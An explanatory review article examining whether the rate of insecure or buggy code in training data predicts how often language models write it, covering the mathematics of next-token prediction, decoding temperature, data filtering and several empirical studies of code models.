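# Does how common a practice is in pretraining data predict how often language models reproduce it?

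## How training text shapes what a model writes

A large language model is a program that produces text, including computer code, one small piece at a time. Developers build it in two stages. During pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of a very large body of text and code, the pretraining corpus, while an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve those predictions. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training, which covers all later training, turns the base model into an assistant that answers requests. It includes instruction tuning, which trains the model on examples of requests and good answers, and preference training, which makes highly rated answers more likely.

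Much of the corpus is ordinary human writing, so it contains some insecure code, stereotypes, false beliefs and accounts of rule-breaking. A practice's corpus rate is the share of relevant passages that show it, and its output rate is the share of relevant model outputs that show it. Frequency matching means that the two rates are equal for the same kind of context, and amplification means that the output rate is higher. Because language models learn by prediction, the mathematics of training gives reason to expect frequency matching within each context, but not across the corpus as a whole.

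### Next-token prediction

A language model processes text as tokens, which are short words, fragments of longer words, or punctuation marks. Given the text so far, called the context, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the corpus.

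In a large corpus the same context turns up many times with different continuations. Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models*, gives the example "She is excellent at her role as a", which "doctor", "lawyer", "reviewer" or "mother" may follow, each with its own frequency. No single guess suits every occurrence. Take the simplest case, a context with two possible continuations, and let p be the fraction of occurrences that continue the first way. If the model gives that continuation probability q, its average loss is

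−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

The slope of this expression with respect to q is (q − p) / (q(1 − q)), which is zero only at q = p. Any other value of q makes the expression larger. *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (Saunshi, Malladi and Arora, 2020) states the general result that, for every context in the corpus, only the true conditional distribution minimises cross-entropy. This distribution is the frequency of each continuation given the text before it.

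In a hypothetical corpus of code, every passage is either secure or insecure. Careful files supply 80% of the passages, and 10% of those are insecure. Careless files supply the other 20%, and 80% of those are insecure. The overall rate of insecure passages is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.24, or 24%. A model that predicted 24% everywhere would have an average loss of about 0.55 (in natural logarithms). A model that predicted 10% in careful files and 80% in careless ones would have a loss of about 0.36. Training therefore pushes the model to predict the rate for each type of file instead of the overall rate, provided that something in the text indicates the type.

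Actual models only approximate this optimum. Saunshi and colleagues attribute the gap to imperfect optimisation, finite data and limits on what a model can represent. Thrampoulidis adds that the function that converts a model's raw scores into probabilities never outputs zero, so the model always assigns some probability to continuations that don't appear in the corpus.

Measurements suggest that base models nonetheless stay fairly close to the statistics of their text. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) examined more than 1,400 snapshots of models during pretraining. Three quantities explained up to 98% of the variance in the models' word probabilities: the word's overall frequency, its frequency after the few words before it, and its similarity in meaning to the context. As training went on,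 the predictions tracked single-word frequency less and longer sequences more. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) drew 50 answers to each question and grouped those that meant the same. They found that base models answering directly were well calibrated. When about 70% of a model's samples agreed, the agreed answer was right about 70% of the time. This is indirect support for frequency matching, because the study compared the samples with correct answers, not with how often each answer appears in the corpus.

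### The prompt selects the frequency

A user's prompt rarely states what kind of document it belongs to. The model has to work with clues. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, describe the ideal predictor in this situation as a weighted average:

P(output | prompt) = Σ P(output | type, prompt) × P(type | prompt)

The sum runs over the types of document in the corpus, with each type weighted by how strongly the prompt points to it. Suppose a prompt looks careless with probability 0.9. The predicted rate of insecure code is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73, or 73%, three times the overall corpus rate. The model has still learned correctly, because 73% is the correct conditional frequency for that prompt. If the prompt instead looks careful with probability 0.9, the prediction is 17%. This adjustment of output to the kind of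 text the prompt suggests is called context conditioning.

Without any clues, the odds that a file is careless are 20 to 80. To raise them to 90 to 10, the clues together must be 36 times as common in careless files as in careful ones. Two independent clues are enough if each is six times as common. An insecure passage is itself a clue that the file is careless. If passages within a file are independent once the file's type is fixed, seeing one insecure passage raises the chance that the next is insecure from 24% to about 57%, while seeing one secure passage instead lowers it to about 14%. Xie and colleagues proved their results for an idealised pretraining distribution and checked them on small synthetic datasets, so the formula models what large systems do but does not describe how they work.

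Experiments on code show a strong effect of context. Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, introduced a potential bug by changing one operator in the code that a model had to complete. This cut the pass rate of one model, CodeGen-2B-mono, by more than half. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, tested current coding agents, which are assistants that read and edit whole repositories, on 20 pairs of tasks from real C/C++ projects. Both versions in a pair had the same task, but similar code elsewhere in the repository was secure in one and insecure in the other. The share of secure solutions was on average 35.4 percentage points lower with the insecure code.

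The effect was much weaker when the agents wrote a new web application alongside functionally independent ones. Insecure neighbours lowered scores by an average of 3.4 points compared with no neighbours, and neighbours made little difference when their kinds of flaw could not arise in the new task. That pattern fits the copying of specific code better than a general inference that the repository is carelessly written, and the weighted average above covers only the inference. Sun and colleagues varied the context but did not examine the training data, so their figures measure context conditioning, not frequency matching.

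### Temperature and greedy decoding

In ordinary sampling, a program produces text by drawing each token at random according to the model's probabilities. Most systems also have a temperature setting, T, which reshapes the probabilities before each draw. The standard rule, given in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026), raises each probability to the power 1/T, then divides by the total so that the results sum to one.

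p′ᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

At T = 1 the probabilities stay the same. At T = 0.5 the exponent is 2, so a practice with probability 30%, against a single alternative at 70%, falls to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.49), or about 16%, and the alternative rises to about 84%. As T approaches zero the rule becomes greedy decoding, which always takes the likeliest token, so the 70% practice appears every time. With two alternatives, a low temperature therefore amplifies a practice that starts above 50% and suppresses one that starts below it.

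The one-half threshold holds only for two options. If an insecure call has probability 30% and seven different secure calls have 10% each, the insecure call is the most likely token. Its probability rises to about 56% at T = 0.5, and greedy decoding picks it every time, although the secure calls had 70% of the original probability. Temperature also applies to one token at a time, and *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) proves that the result differs from applying the same power to whole sequences. The figures of 16% and 84% are therefore exact only when a single token determines which practice the model writes.

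Totals over many prompts can also hide the effect. In the code corpus example, suppose 80% of prompts are clearly careful and 20% clearly careless. Greedy decoding lowers the share of insecure code from 10% to 0% on the careful prompts and raises it from 80% to 100% on the careless ones, so the total only falls from 24% to 20%. *Who Gets Unmasked?* (Che, Haque and colleagues, 2026) reports a similarly small shift in real output. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote stories about people in 60 occupations, greedy decoding raised the share of female protagonists only from 78.6% to 81.7%.

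Lowering the temperature brings a model's wording closer to its training corpus. In *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using RUSTY-DAWG*, Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024) searched the whole corpus behind the Pythia models for sequences generated by the largest model. At the default setting, 93% of ten-token sequences were absent from the corpus. The figure fell to 71% at a temperature of 0.5 and 69% under greedy decoding. A practice's rate in model output is therefore hard to compare with its rate in the corpus unless the decoding settings are known.

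Long outputs add another source of drift. Small errors in a model's probabilities can shift the average, because the model conditions each new passage on the text it has already written. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) describes how these errors accumulate. Conditioning on context would not shift the average by itself, because runs that start insecure and runs that start secure balance out at 24%.

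### The arithmetic of changing the corpus

Developers who want a model to write insecure code less often can change the corpus in two main ways. Data filtering removes insecure passages before training. Upweighting makes chosen passages count for more, usually by repeating them or adding similar ones. In the example, 24 of every 100 passages are insecure and 76 are secure. A filter that removes three quarters of the insecure passages leaves 6 insecure and 76 secure, a corpus rate of 6/82, or about 7%. Tripling the secure passages instead leaves 24 insecure and 228 secure, a rate of 24/252, or about 10%.

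The filter divides the odds of insecure to secure code by four, and the tripling divides them by three. If both operations work evenly across the corpus, the rates within each kind of file change as follows.

| | Original | Three quarters of insecure passages removed | Secure passages tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole corpus | 24% | 7% | 10% |
| Careful files | 10% | 3% | 4% |
| Careless files | 80% | 50% | 57% |

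A filter that looks very effective when judged by the overall rate still leaves about a 50% chance of the practice in careless files. The problem would appear nearly gone when the retrained model is tested on tidy prompts, but not when it is tested inside a messy repository. Real filters are also uneven. One that discards careless files lowers the corpus rate to 10%, but then nothing in the corpus resembles a careless prompt, so conditional frequencies no longer determine how the model will respond to one.

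### From base model to assistant

Post-training changes the probabilities a model learned in pretraining. Instruction tuning normally keeps the cross-entropy loss but replaces the corpus with chosen requests and answers, so the pull towards training frequencies that *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) derives for pretraining also applies to these new examples. Reinforcement learning instead scores whole outputs and raises the probability of those with high scores. For a common version that penalises departures from the base model, Talwar and colleagues give the ideal result as the base probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and renormalised, where r is the reward and β the strength of the penalty. If insecure code earns a reward 3β lower than secure code, a base rate of 73% insecure code falls to about 12%. If the reward depends only on whether the program runs, and both versions run, the rate stays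 at 73%. Post-training can thus suppress some practices and leave others almost unchanged. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues note in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that base models may copy factual errors from their corpora, and that post-training reduces some of these, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Post-training may also weaken the link between probability and frequency. When Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B, the one further trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers was less well calibrated than the base and instruction-tuned versions. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025), however, reports better calibration after instruction tuning and reinforcement learning together, and worse calibration after either alone.

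### Three hypotheses

One hypothesis is that the more common a practice is in the corpus, the more often models reproduce it, largely regardless of the prompt. In the code example, the output rate would stay near 24% for both tidy and untidy prompts and drop to about 7% after filtering. A rival hypothesis is that models respond to signs of quality in the prompt. The output rate would then range from about 10% to about 80% depending on how tidy the prompt looks, and the overall figure of 24% would predict very little. Post-training may also override both effects, in which case an assistant's output rate would differ from its base model's and would hardly respond to changes in the corpus or the prompt.

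Each hypothesis needs a different experiment. Retraining a model on an altered corpus with the prompts held fixed tests whether a practice's frequency in the training data affects how often the model reproduces it. Changing the prompt with the model held fixed tests the influence of signs of quality in the prompt, and comparing a base model with the assistant built from it tests the influence of post-training. The hypotheses can each be partly right. The agents that Sun and colleagues tested had all been through post-training but still wrote less secure code when the surrounding code was insecure, so post-training does not fully override this tendency, at least for code. A study that measures only outputs cannot establish frequency matching, even if its guess about the training data is plausible.

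How common a practice is can mean either its corpus rate, which is its share of the corpus, or its absolute count, which is the number of times it occurs. Insecure passages have the same share whether there are 24 in a hundred or 24 million in a hundred million, but the larger corpus gives the model far more opportunities to learn the pattern. Conditional frequencies depend only on shares, although there is evidence that the absolute count can matter more for rarely mentioned facts. The distinction matters when choosing between filtering and upweighting. If 24 of a hundred passages are insecure and the rest are secure, removing three quarters of the insecure ones or quadrupling the secure ones gives the same insecure share, about 7%, but filtering leaves 6 insecure passages and upweighting leaves all 24.

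## Insecure and low-quality Python code, before and after cleaning the training data

Most research on insecure AI-written code counts flaws in the output of commercial models whose training data is secret. Improta, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *Quality In, Quality Out*, counted flaws in the training data as well. They extracted about 5.5 million Python functions with English descriptions from The Stack, a public collection of source code. They used four fifths of these (4,413,130) as training data and drew the test prompts from another tenth (551,641). Each prompt contained a function's description, name and parameters.

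The team looked for flaws with Semgrep, a static analyser that searches code for known bad patterns without running it. Its 686 rules covered security flaws and milder problems, such as dead code or opening a file without stating its text encoding. Semgrep flagged 219,723 training functions, or 4.98%, and found syntax errors in another 0.84%. Two of the researchers checked 400 of the flagged issues by hand and judged 97.75% of them genuine.

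Improta and colleagues then fine-tuned two versions of DeepSeek-Coder-Instruct-1.3B, a small open coding model. They trained one on the full set and the other on a cleaned set without the flagged and syntactically broken functions. Both versions generated code for all 551,641 test prompts. Semgrep flagged 5.85% of the functions from the model trained on the full set and 2.16% of those from the model trained on the cleaned set, a 63% reduction. Given a prompt to hash a vehicle's listing number, the first model used MD5, which is insecure for cryptographic purposes, and the second used SHA-256.

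Cleaning the data barely affected the models' ability to solve programming problems. They solved 51% and 50% of HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems with automatic tests. Since the two versions differed only in their fine-tuning data, the experiment is good evidence that flawed training examples cause flawed output.

### Similar totals, different types of issue

The model's overall output rate of 5.85% was close to the corpus rate of 4.98%, which is consistent with frequency matching plus slight amplification, but its mix of issue types was different. Violations of Python best practice made up about 53% of the issues in the training set but only 25% in the output, while maintainability issues rose from about 20% to 65%. The test prompts came from the same pool as the training functions, so a model that matched frequencies in every context should have come close to the corpus rate for each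 type of issue as well as overall.

Shares are awkward to compare because a rise in one forces the others down, so the table below converts the published totals and shares into issues per 100 functions. The training column is approximate because its shares are rounded.

| Issues per 100 functions | Training set | Model before fine-tuning | Fine-tuned on full set | Fine-tuned on cleaned set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
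| Best practice | 3.7 | 5.2 | 3.3 | 0.8 |
| Maintainability | 1.4 | 5.0 | 8.7 | 2.5 |
| Security | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Correctness | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| All types | 7.0 | 11.4 | 13.3 | 4.1 |

Only best-practice and correctness issues appeared in the model's output at close to their rates in the training set. The model produced maintainability issues at about six times their training-set rate, and security issues about a third less often. Improta and colleagues trace most of the rise in maintainability issues to two habits that are rare in human code. The model left the parentheses off method calls, so that Python refers to the method without running it, and it wrote "if" statements whose two branches do the same thing. The close match in the totals is therefore partly a coincidence. The match also depends on counting flagged functions instead of issues, since flagged functions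 averaged 2.3 issues in the output and 1.4 in the training set.

The rate of syntax errors in the output tracked the rate in the training data even less closely. Syntax errors affected 0.84% of training functions but 7.13% of the functions written by the model trained on them. Removing every broken function from the training set lowered the output rate only to 6.68%, so most of these errors must be the model's own mistakes.

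### Why flaws remain after cleaning

The cleaned training set contained no functions that Semgrep would flag, but the model trained on it still wrote flagged code 2.16% of the time. Gaps in Semgrep's rules don't obviously explain this, because Semgrep checked the output with the same rules and would miss the same flaws there.

Earlier training is a more likely source of the flaws. DeepSeek-Coder had already been trained on 2 trillion tokens, 87% of them code, and Semgrep flagged 7.09% of the functions it wrote before Improta and colleagues fine-tuned it. They call this version "pre-trained only", but it had been through instruction tuning and so was not a base model. They had no access to its pretraining corpus and could not say where its flaws came from. The security figures in the table suggest that some came from earlier training. After fine-tuning on the full set, the rate of security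 issues was 0.9 per 100 functions. Cleaning the set cut that rate by about 45%, compared with 69% for issues of all types.

The model's own mistakes also contributed. Even after cleaning, it produced 2.5 maintainability issues per 100 functions, more than the original training set contained.

Some prompts may lead either model to write flawed code. The paper reports an odds ratio of 6.37, which appears to be the number of prompts on which only the full-set model wrote flagged code, divided by the number on which only the cleaned-set model did. If so, this ratio and the two totals imply that both models wrote flagged code on about 1.5% of prompts, and only the cleaned-set model did on about 0.7%. Roughly two thirds of the cleaned-set model's flagged functions therefore came from prompts on which the full-set model also wrote flagged code. Descriptions that mention an outdated method would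 produce this overlap, but so would a habit that both models acquired in pretraining.

The experiment can show only a limited amount about frequency matching because it fine-tuned a model that was already pretrained. The 4.98% is the rate in one fine-tuning set, which the model trained on once, after training on a far larger corpus that nobody outside DeepSeek has measured. The fall from 5.85% to 2.16% is a measured effect of the data, but 5.85% could be close to 4.98% for several reasons. For example, the model could have started at 7.09% and moved part of the way towards the rate in its new data.

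### Other measurements of training code

The measured rate of flawed code in a corpus also depends heavily on the tool used. Improta and colleagues cite an earlier study by Siddiq and colleagues that found quality issues in 39% to 97% of functions, depending on the dataset, using an analyser that also flags long lines and poor indentation. For security issues alone, Semgrep's figures work out at about 1% of The Stack's functions, whereas Xia and Alalfi (2025), in *Taught by the Flawed*, used Bandit and report about 6% of 113,811 functions from another public dataset. Rates in a corpus and in model output can be safely compared only when the same tool measured both.

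Xia and Alalfi also trained two versions of CodeT5, an older code model, one on all their functions and one on only those that passed Bandit. Their comparison is weak evidence because they tested the models on only five prompts. Three prompts produced code too broken to assess for security, and both models answered a fourth securely. The models differed in security only on the fifth, which was about looking up a user in a database. The model trained on all the functions put the username directly into the database query, which allows SQL injection, an attack that inserts commands through user input. The other model used placeholders, the standard defence, although its query didn't run without corrections. Each model gave the same answer on all three attempts, so the security difference comes from a single pair of outputs.

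Experiments that vary the amount of insecure training code are more informative, but they have been small. According to a summary by Improta and colleagues, Cotroneo and colleagues planted vulnerable functions in fine-tuning sets of fewer than 700 examples. The rate of vulnerable output grew faster than the rate of vulnerable training examples, which suggests that models amplify insecure code, at least when it is planted deliberately.

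*Bridging Generation and Training* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 114 papers on data quality and code quality. Ten connect vulnerable training code with insecure output, through corpus audits, tests of model behaviour or deliberate poisoning. Only one links poorly structured training code to poorly structured output, and it measured only the output, proposing the training data as an explanation. He and colleagues stress that few studies change one property of a dataset while holding the model and prompts constant. One exception they describe is a pretraining experiment that kept the architecture and amount of data the same. Removing code that fails to compile made the model's output correct more often. So cleaning the data can improve a model even when most of its mistakes aren't copied from that data, as is the case with syntax errors.

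### Do base models prefer vulnerable code?

If many flaws come from pretraining, base models should favour them. In *Do Language Models Prefer Vulnerable Code?*, Melo, Reis and colleagues tested six base models for code, with 3 to 13 billion parameters, on 2,516 pairs of snippets from real security fixes. Each pair contained the vulnerable code and the patched version. The researchers computed the probability each model assigned to the two snippets, without having it generate any code, and they report a bias towards the vulnerable one in about 92% of pairs.

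The 92% figure counts a pair if any of three measures favours the vulnerable version. Two of them, perplexity and entropy, are averages per token. Perplexity is lower when the text is more predictable to the model, and entropy is lower when the model concentrates its probability on fewer possible next tokens. Each favoured the patched version in roughly 75% of pairs. The third measure, the sum of the log probabilities of all the tokens in a snippet, favoured the vulnerable version in about 85% of pairs and accounts for most of the 92%.

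Summing log-probabilities penalises longer snippets, because every token has a probability below one and so lowers the total. Patches tend to add code, such as a check that an index is within bounds, and the patched snippets were on average 71 to 136 tokens longer, depending on how each model splits text. Suppose a vulnerable snippet has 100 tokens and a perplexity of 5. Its total is −100 × ln 5, or about −161. A patched version with 171 tokens and a perplexity of 4 is more predictable per token, but its total is −171 × ln 4, or about −237. This measure would show a strong preference for the vulnerable version, mostly because it is shorter.

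Melo and colleagues argue that length does not explain their result, because the difference in length between paired versions had almost no correlation with which one the model preferred (−0.078 for one model, CodeLlama-7B). This check isn't convincing, because if a modest amount of extra code is usually enough to decide the comparison, adding more changes nothing, and the correlation will be weak even though length decides most cases. Elsewhere in the paper, they accept that patch length may be confounded with preference. Perplexity isn't a neutral measure either, since a patch that adds routine, predictable lines lowers the average without making the security decision itself more likely.

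Their opening example avoids the problem. It is a patch to NumPy, a widely used Python library, that moves an existing bounds check earlier in the code. Judging from the published scores, both versions have about 187 tokens, and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B still gave the vulnerable version the higher total, −300.22 against −305.13. A set of such equal-length pairs would be a much better test than the full dataset.

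Even a sound preference score would not measure how often a model writes insecure code. Melo and colleagues reason that under greedy decoding a model would write whichever version has the higher total, but greedy decoding chooses one token at a time, so the outcome depends on the point where the two versions first differ. Most functions can also be written securely in many ways, and the patch is only one of them. The paper attributes the bias to insecure patterns in training data, but the researchers did not examine any corpus to check, for example, how often each bug and its fix appeared.

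Models do far better when they can compare secure and vulnerable code side by side. In *TOSSS*, Damie, Makhanu and colleagues (2026) showed 14 models a vulnerable function and its repaired version in random order and asked which they preferred, without mentioning security. On average, the models picked the secure version about 75% of the time. The best, GLM-5, reached 88% on C and C++ code, and the worst, Mistral Large, did no better than chance. Most of these models were post-trained assistants and the task was different, so the contrast with Melo and colleagues doesn't isolate an effect of post-training. It does suggest that an inability to recognize secure code is not the main problem in the stronger models.

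### Insecure code from current models

The newest benchmarks report far higher rates than the 5.85% in the experiment by Improta and colleagues. But nearly every task in these benchmarks involves a security decision that the model can get wrong, whereas most Python functions involve none.

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tests coding agents on 450 tasks built from 150 real vulnerabilities in seven programming languages. Each task asks an agent to fill in a function, write a file or rebuild part of a project, without mentioning security. Hidden tests then check whether the code works and whether a real attack succeeds against it. The six frontier agents produced working code on 73.6% to 91.3% of tasks, but code that was both working and secure on only 16.4% to 25.1%, with Claude Fable 5 scoring highest on this second measure. So between about 66% and 82% of each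 agent's working solutions were insecure. The researchers deliberately favoured difficult vulnerabilities, so these rates don't represent everyday coding.

On simpler Python tasks, *SecureForge* (Einstein, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that frontier models wrote code with a detectable weakness 23% of the time on average. The prompts described ordinary programming jobs, and the models were explicitly told to write secure code. Here too, the choice of prompts raises the rate, because the researchers kept only those that had already led a model to write flawed code.

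*Broken by Default* (Blain and Noiseux, 2026) reports a figure of 55.8% for seven older or smaller models, including GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5, on 500 security-critical prompts. Blain and Noiseux founded the company that makes the analyser they used, so some caution is warranted. However, for 1,055 findings the tool produced a concrete input that triggers the fault. In a smaller sample, six other analysis tools together missed nearly all the flaws proven this way. Benchmarks that rely on ordinary static analysis tools, including Semgrep, may therefore severely undercount some kinds of flaw.

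To see whether models are improving, Cannavale and colleagues ran the same test on successive versions of GPT, Claude Sonnet and Llama, and concluded that models were becoming smarter but not safer. They tracked the gap between how often a model's code works and how often it both works and passes security tests. The gap narrowed for GPT and Claude Sonnet but not for Llama. Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, repeated the comparison with 32 models from seven other families or newer generations, drawing 100 samples for each of 119 tasks. In every family, the newest models wrote more code that was both working and secure than the first ones did. No family closed the gap, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's was as wide as the one reported for Llama.

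So the claim that insecurity stays flat across model generations is too strong, though progress is uneven. Where the rate of insecure code does stay flat, models may be reproducing a constant share of insecure code in their training data, but post-training that rewarded code only for working could produce the same pattern. None of these studies measured a training corpus, so they cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

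Individual weaknesses offer a better way to tell. Santos de Moura and colleagues found that most models still fail to prevent log injection, in which an attacker forges entries in a program's records. Some of the newest proprietary models are worse at avoiding memory and integer errors that their predecessors had handled. Blain and Noiseux found flaws in 87% of outputs on integer arithmetic but 25% of those on cryptography. They suggest that most C code on the internet lacks the check that prevents an integer overflow when a program reserves memory, and that models have learned to leave it out. This is a plausible case of frequency matching, but they did not count how often public C code includes the check, which would be an easy test.

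### Training and prompting for secure code

Besides removing bad examples, developers can add good ones after pretraining. In 2024, He, Vero and colleagues introduced SafeCoder, an early method of this kind that includes security examples in instruction tuning. ProSec, from Xu, Su and colleagues, generates programming scenarios around known types of weakness and fine-tunes the model on them. Einstein and colleagues object that such methods need access to the model's weights, which users of commercial models don't have, and can damage coding ability. Improta and colleagues show that filtering, at least, can avoid this damage. Fine-tuning on insecure code can also make a model malicious well beyond programming.

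The quality of the examples seems to matter more than their number. In an experiment by He and colleagues, a carefully checked set of security fixes gave better control over security, and more correct code, than an unchecked set about 19 times as large. That is hard to explain if only the absolute number of secure examples matters, although the model may also have learned bad patterns from the unchecked set.

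Users can't retrain a commercial model, but they can ask it for secure code, though asking alone helps only slightly. Blain and Noiseux tested five models on 50 prompts each and found that security instructions lowered the share of vulnerable programs from 64.8% to 60.8%, or ten fewer programs out of 250. Memory errors hardly changed. When Damie and colleagues asked models to pick the more secure of two functions instead of the one they preferred, the average score rose by only two to three percentage points. This may be because the stronger models already chose well, but that explanation doesn't apply to Blain and Noiseux's prompts.

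Blain and Noiseux also asked models to review 89 proven flaws from the models' own code, and the models recognised 78.7% of them. Evidently, models sometimes write flaws that they can recognise in review, even when the prompt asks for secure code.

More specific instructions work better. Einstein and colleagues collected prompts on which a model failed, then had another model repeatedly rewrite the standing instructions in response to the flaws that Semgrep found. The resulting instructions cut the rate of vulnerable code by up to 48% on new tasks, with little or no loss in the share of programs that passed their tests. Semgrep also scored the final results, so part of the gain could come from avoiding the patterns it detects. On tasks from real coding sessions, the share of working programs with no detected flaws also rose by up to 13.5%.

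In Blain and Noiseux's test, a general request for secure code moved the output by only a few points. But Sun and colleagues found that coding agents do reproduce vulnerabilities already present in a code base. One possible reason for the difference is that programmers in the training data seldom write "make this secure" above their code, so the phrase may predict what follows less well than the surrounding code does.

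## Known bugs and outdated calls that models repeat

Cleaning a code corpus can show that flawed training code leads to flawed output, but it changes thousands of examples at once, so it can't link one mistake to one passage in the corpus. Researchers can look for that link using bugs that programmers later fixed. They can give a model the code above the faulty line, see whether it writes the faulty or the corrected version, and search its training data for both.

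Jesse, Ahmed and colleagues (2023) carried out the first part of this test in *Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs*. They used 16,899 pairs of one-statement bugs and their fixes from ManySStuBs4J, a collection drawn from open-source Java projects. In many pairs, the bug and the fix differ only in a variable name, a number or the choice of method. OpenAI's Codex Davinci, an early code model, wrote the exact bug in 4,452 cases, the exact fix in 2,267 and something else in the other 10,180. Across nine models, the ratio of bugs to fixes ranged from 1.30 to 2.10.

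Programmers had fixed all of these bugs by February 2019, before OpenAI gathered the training data for Codex. Jesse and colleagues therefore thought the data was more likely to contain the fixes than the bugs, but they couldn't check because they had no access to it.

### Looking up each version in the corpus

*Model See, Model Do?* (Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with models whose training code is largely public: three sizes of StarCoder2, Mellum-4B and SmolLM3. All five were trained on The Stack v2, the successor to the code collection that Improta and colleagues used, although Mellum's developers also added private data.

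The Stack v2 takes up 68 terabytes, so the team searched a compressed index of it called a Data Portrait. The index is a Bloom filter, a table that records each snippet by marking a few positions computed from its text. To look up a snippet, the program checks whether all of its positions are marked. Different snippets can share positions, which produces a false match about 0.1% of the time, but the filter never misses a snippet that is in the index.

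This index splits each file into consecutive stretches of 50 characters, ignoring spaces and line breaks. Any passage of at least 99 characters must contain one complete stretch, so the researchers padded shorter statements to that length with the code on either side. The padding makes the test less precise, because a matching stretch always covers the middle of the padded passage but can miss the characters that distinguish the bug from the fix. Some pairs that appear to have both versions in the corpus may therefore have only one. The index can also miss a bug that appears in the corpus with different code around it.

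The Stack v2 contained neither the bug nor the fix in 67% of pairs, both in 13%, only the fix in 14% and only the bug in 7%. Overall, it contained the fix in 27% of pairs and the bug in 19%.

Each model then received up to 2,048 tokens of the code above the line and wrote five completions at a temperature of 0.8. Al-Kaswan and colleagues counted a completion as a bug or a fix only if it matched the buggy or fixed line exactly. Although fixes were more common in the corpus, every model wrote the bug more often than the fix in all four groups. The models reproduced bugs most often when the corpus contained only the bug, and least often when it contained neither version. When the corpus contained only the fix, StarCoder2 was slightly more likely to write it, but there was little or no difference for SmolLM3.

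The counting method probably exaggerates how much more often models write the bugs than the fixes. The main comparison is between pairs where at least one of the five completions was the bug and none was the fix, and pairs where the reverse happened. Suppose a model writes the bug 20% of the time and the fix 10% of the time. With five independent attempts, about 42% of pairs would count as bug only and 16% as fix only, which turns a ratio of 2 to 1 into one of 2.6 to 1. However, the method can't make the less frequent of the two appear more frequent.

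### Likelihood measures disagree

Al-Kaswan and colleagues also compared the probabilities that the models assigned to the buggy and fixed versions. Which version the models favoured depended on how the researchers combined the token probabilities. The table shows the share of pairs in which StarCoder2-7B favoured the fix on three measures: the probability of the least likely token, perplexity, and the arithmetic mean of the token probabilities.

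| Found in The Stack v2 | Pairs | Least likely token | Perplexity | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither version | 11,286 | 76% | 57% | 54% |
| Both versions | 2,169 | 73% | 51% | 49% |
| Only the fix | 2,335 | 68% | 62% | 60% |
| Only the bug | 1,109 | 78% | 44% | 38% |

Perplexity and the mean both shift towards whichever version was in the corpus. SmolLM3 shows the same pattern with smaller differences. Its perplexity favoured the fix in 54% of pairs when the corpus contained only the fix, and in 44% when it contained only the bug. Mellum's results are harder to use because its published perplexity figures conflict with its geometric means, although the two should agree because one is the inverse of the other.

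Fixes score higher than bugs in every group when compared by their least likely token. Al-Kaswan and colleagues interpret this as a sign that models have learned that the fix is better but still write the bug when they generate code. The two results need not conflict. Suppose the tokens of a bug have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, and each of the three tokens of the fix has a probability of 0.4. The fix's least likely token has the higher probability, at 0.4 against 0.1, but the bug has the higher mean and the lower perplexity. The model would write the bug 8.1% of the time and the fix 6.4% of the time.

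Ties may also affect this measure. A bug and its fix often start with the same tokens, which have identical probabilities because the code above them is the same. If one of these shared tokens is the least likely token in both versions, the versions tie. The published shares have no category for ties, and counting them for the fix would consistently favour it. Oddly, this measure also favours the fix more when only the bug was in the corpus than when only the fix was.

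When the corpus contains neither version, even perplexity is lower for the fix in most pairs, yet the models still write the bug more often. One possible reason is that the table counts every pair equally, whereas the output depends mainly on pairs in which at least one version is fairly likely. Those pairs may favour the bug. Many other pairs may slightly favour the fix even though both versions are too unlikely to appear in five attempts.

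### Why models write the bug more often

The selection of the pairs explains part of the result. In every pair, a programmer wrote the bug first, and the collection leaves out lines that programmers got right the first time. A model that perfectly imitated first drafts would therefore write the bug on every one of these prompts. Jesse and colleagues cite earlier research that found such bugs about once in 1,600 lines, but a model that writes twice as many bugs as fixes on these prompts is not necessarily amplifying the overall rate of bugs in its corpus.

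These bugs also tend to look natural, since many of them got past tests and reviewers. Jesse and colleagues found that Codex's exact reproductions of known bugs and of their fixes had similar average likelihoods. This is only weak evidence of naturalness, because the comparison covers only lines the model had already generated. Al-Kaswan and colleagues ran a better test, comparing the probabilities of the buggy and fixed versions after the same code, and got mixed results.

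The surrounding code can also make a mistake more likely. In an example from *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2025), a Java programmer comparing two shapes, p1 and p2, meant to read the outline of p2 but wrote p1 again, and GPT-3.5 made the same mistake. Guo and colleagues tested seven models on 546 historical bugs and on ordinary lines of similar structure, from the same files where possible. GPT-4 exactly reproduced 30% of the ordinary lines but only 12% of the corrected versions of the buggy lines, which suggests that models also have more trouble in places where programmers made mistakes.

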